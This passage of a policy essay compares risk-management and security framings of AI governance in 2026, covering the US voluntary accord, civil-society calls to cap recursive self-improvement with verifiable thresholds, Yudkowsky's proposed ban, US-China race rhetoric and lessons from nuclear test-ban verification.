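American federal policy may matter most, because the United States has authority over most of the leading developers. The commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) argues that the White House accord turned self-regulation into state policy, with no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes the United States as opposed to global controls and China as open to oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses, so its openness does not yet show that it would accept inspections.

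These explanations fit the differences between countries better than vocabulary does. EU and American officials use many of the same terms, but the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, while the US government relies on a "morally binding" accord. Risk language probably has a smaller effect, which is to make inaction easier to defend. An official who has set up a testing programme can claim to have responded to a warning, even if nobody has slowed AI development.

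### Risk rules as a foothold

Some of the strongest demands for restraint in 2026 depend on risk management methods. In CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), civil society groups ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They note that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts can verify.

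Suppose one developer's policy sets the danger threshold at a doubling of the speed of AI progress, a second developer's policy sets it at a tripling, and a third developer has no threshold. A regulator could require all three to halt at a doubling. The first developer could hardly call that threshold absurd, because it chose the figure itself, and the other two would lose the advantage of having been less careful.

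The groups also want an authority that can require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally. They ask for auditors who choose the scope of their own tests, and for an international capacity to respond to a crisis, with appropriate shutdown mechanisms. All of these measures need thresholds, tests or incident reports. A government that rejected the language of risk would still need these tools, under another name, to enforce a halt.

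The weakness of this strategy is that early gains are useful only if someone builds on them. Companies have had thresholds since 2023, but governments have not yet turned any of them into a common limit. Campaigners could spend years improving evaluations while developers keep crossing thresholds.

### Would the language of threat do better?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, rejects the idea of managing this risk, and his position is a clear example of securitisation. In a 2023 essay for Time, he explained that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

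Politicians who adopt the language of threat may apply it to a rival country instead of to AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. It treated China as the danger and more powerful AI as the defence. If governments on both sides reason this way, each one's programme confirms the other's fears, and both build faster. The language of risk at least gives them a reason to examine what their own laboratories are doing.

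Security framing has also produced restraint. Zeff and colleagues compare the push for global AI controls to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic age. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The rivals still feared each other but had also come to fear the weapons. Støre's comparison with arms companies similarly treats the product as the threat, rather than the country that owns it. Carney, who once chaired the Financial Stability Board, draws on the calmer tradition of bank regulation in his proposal for a global "technology stability" body.

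Even nuclear treaties needed measurement tools like those used in risk management. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, after years of dispute over how to measure explosions in the other country. A ban on large training runs would raise the same problem of verification. Brakel wants countries to invest now in hardware that could verify what data centres are doing, so that an agreement between the United States and China would not have to wait for the technology.
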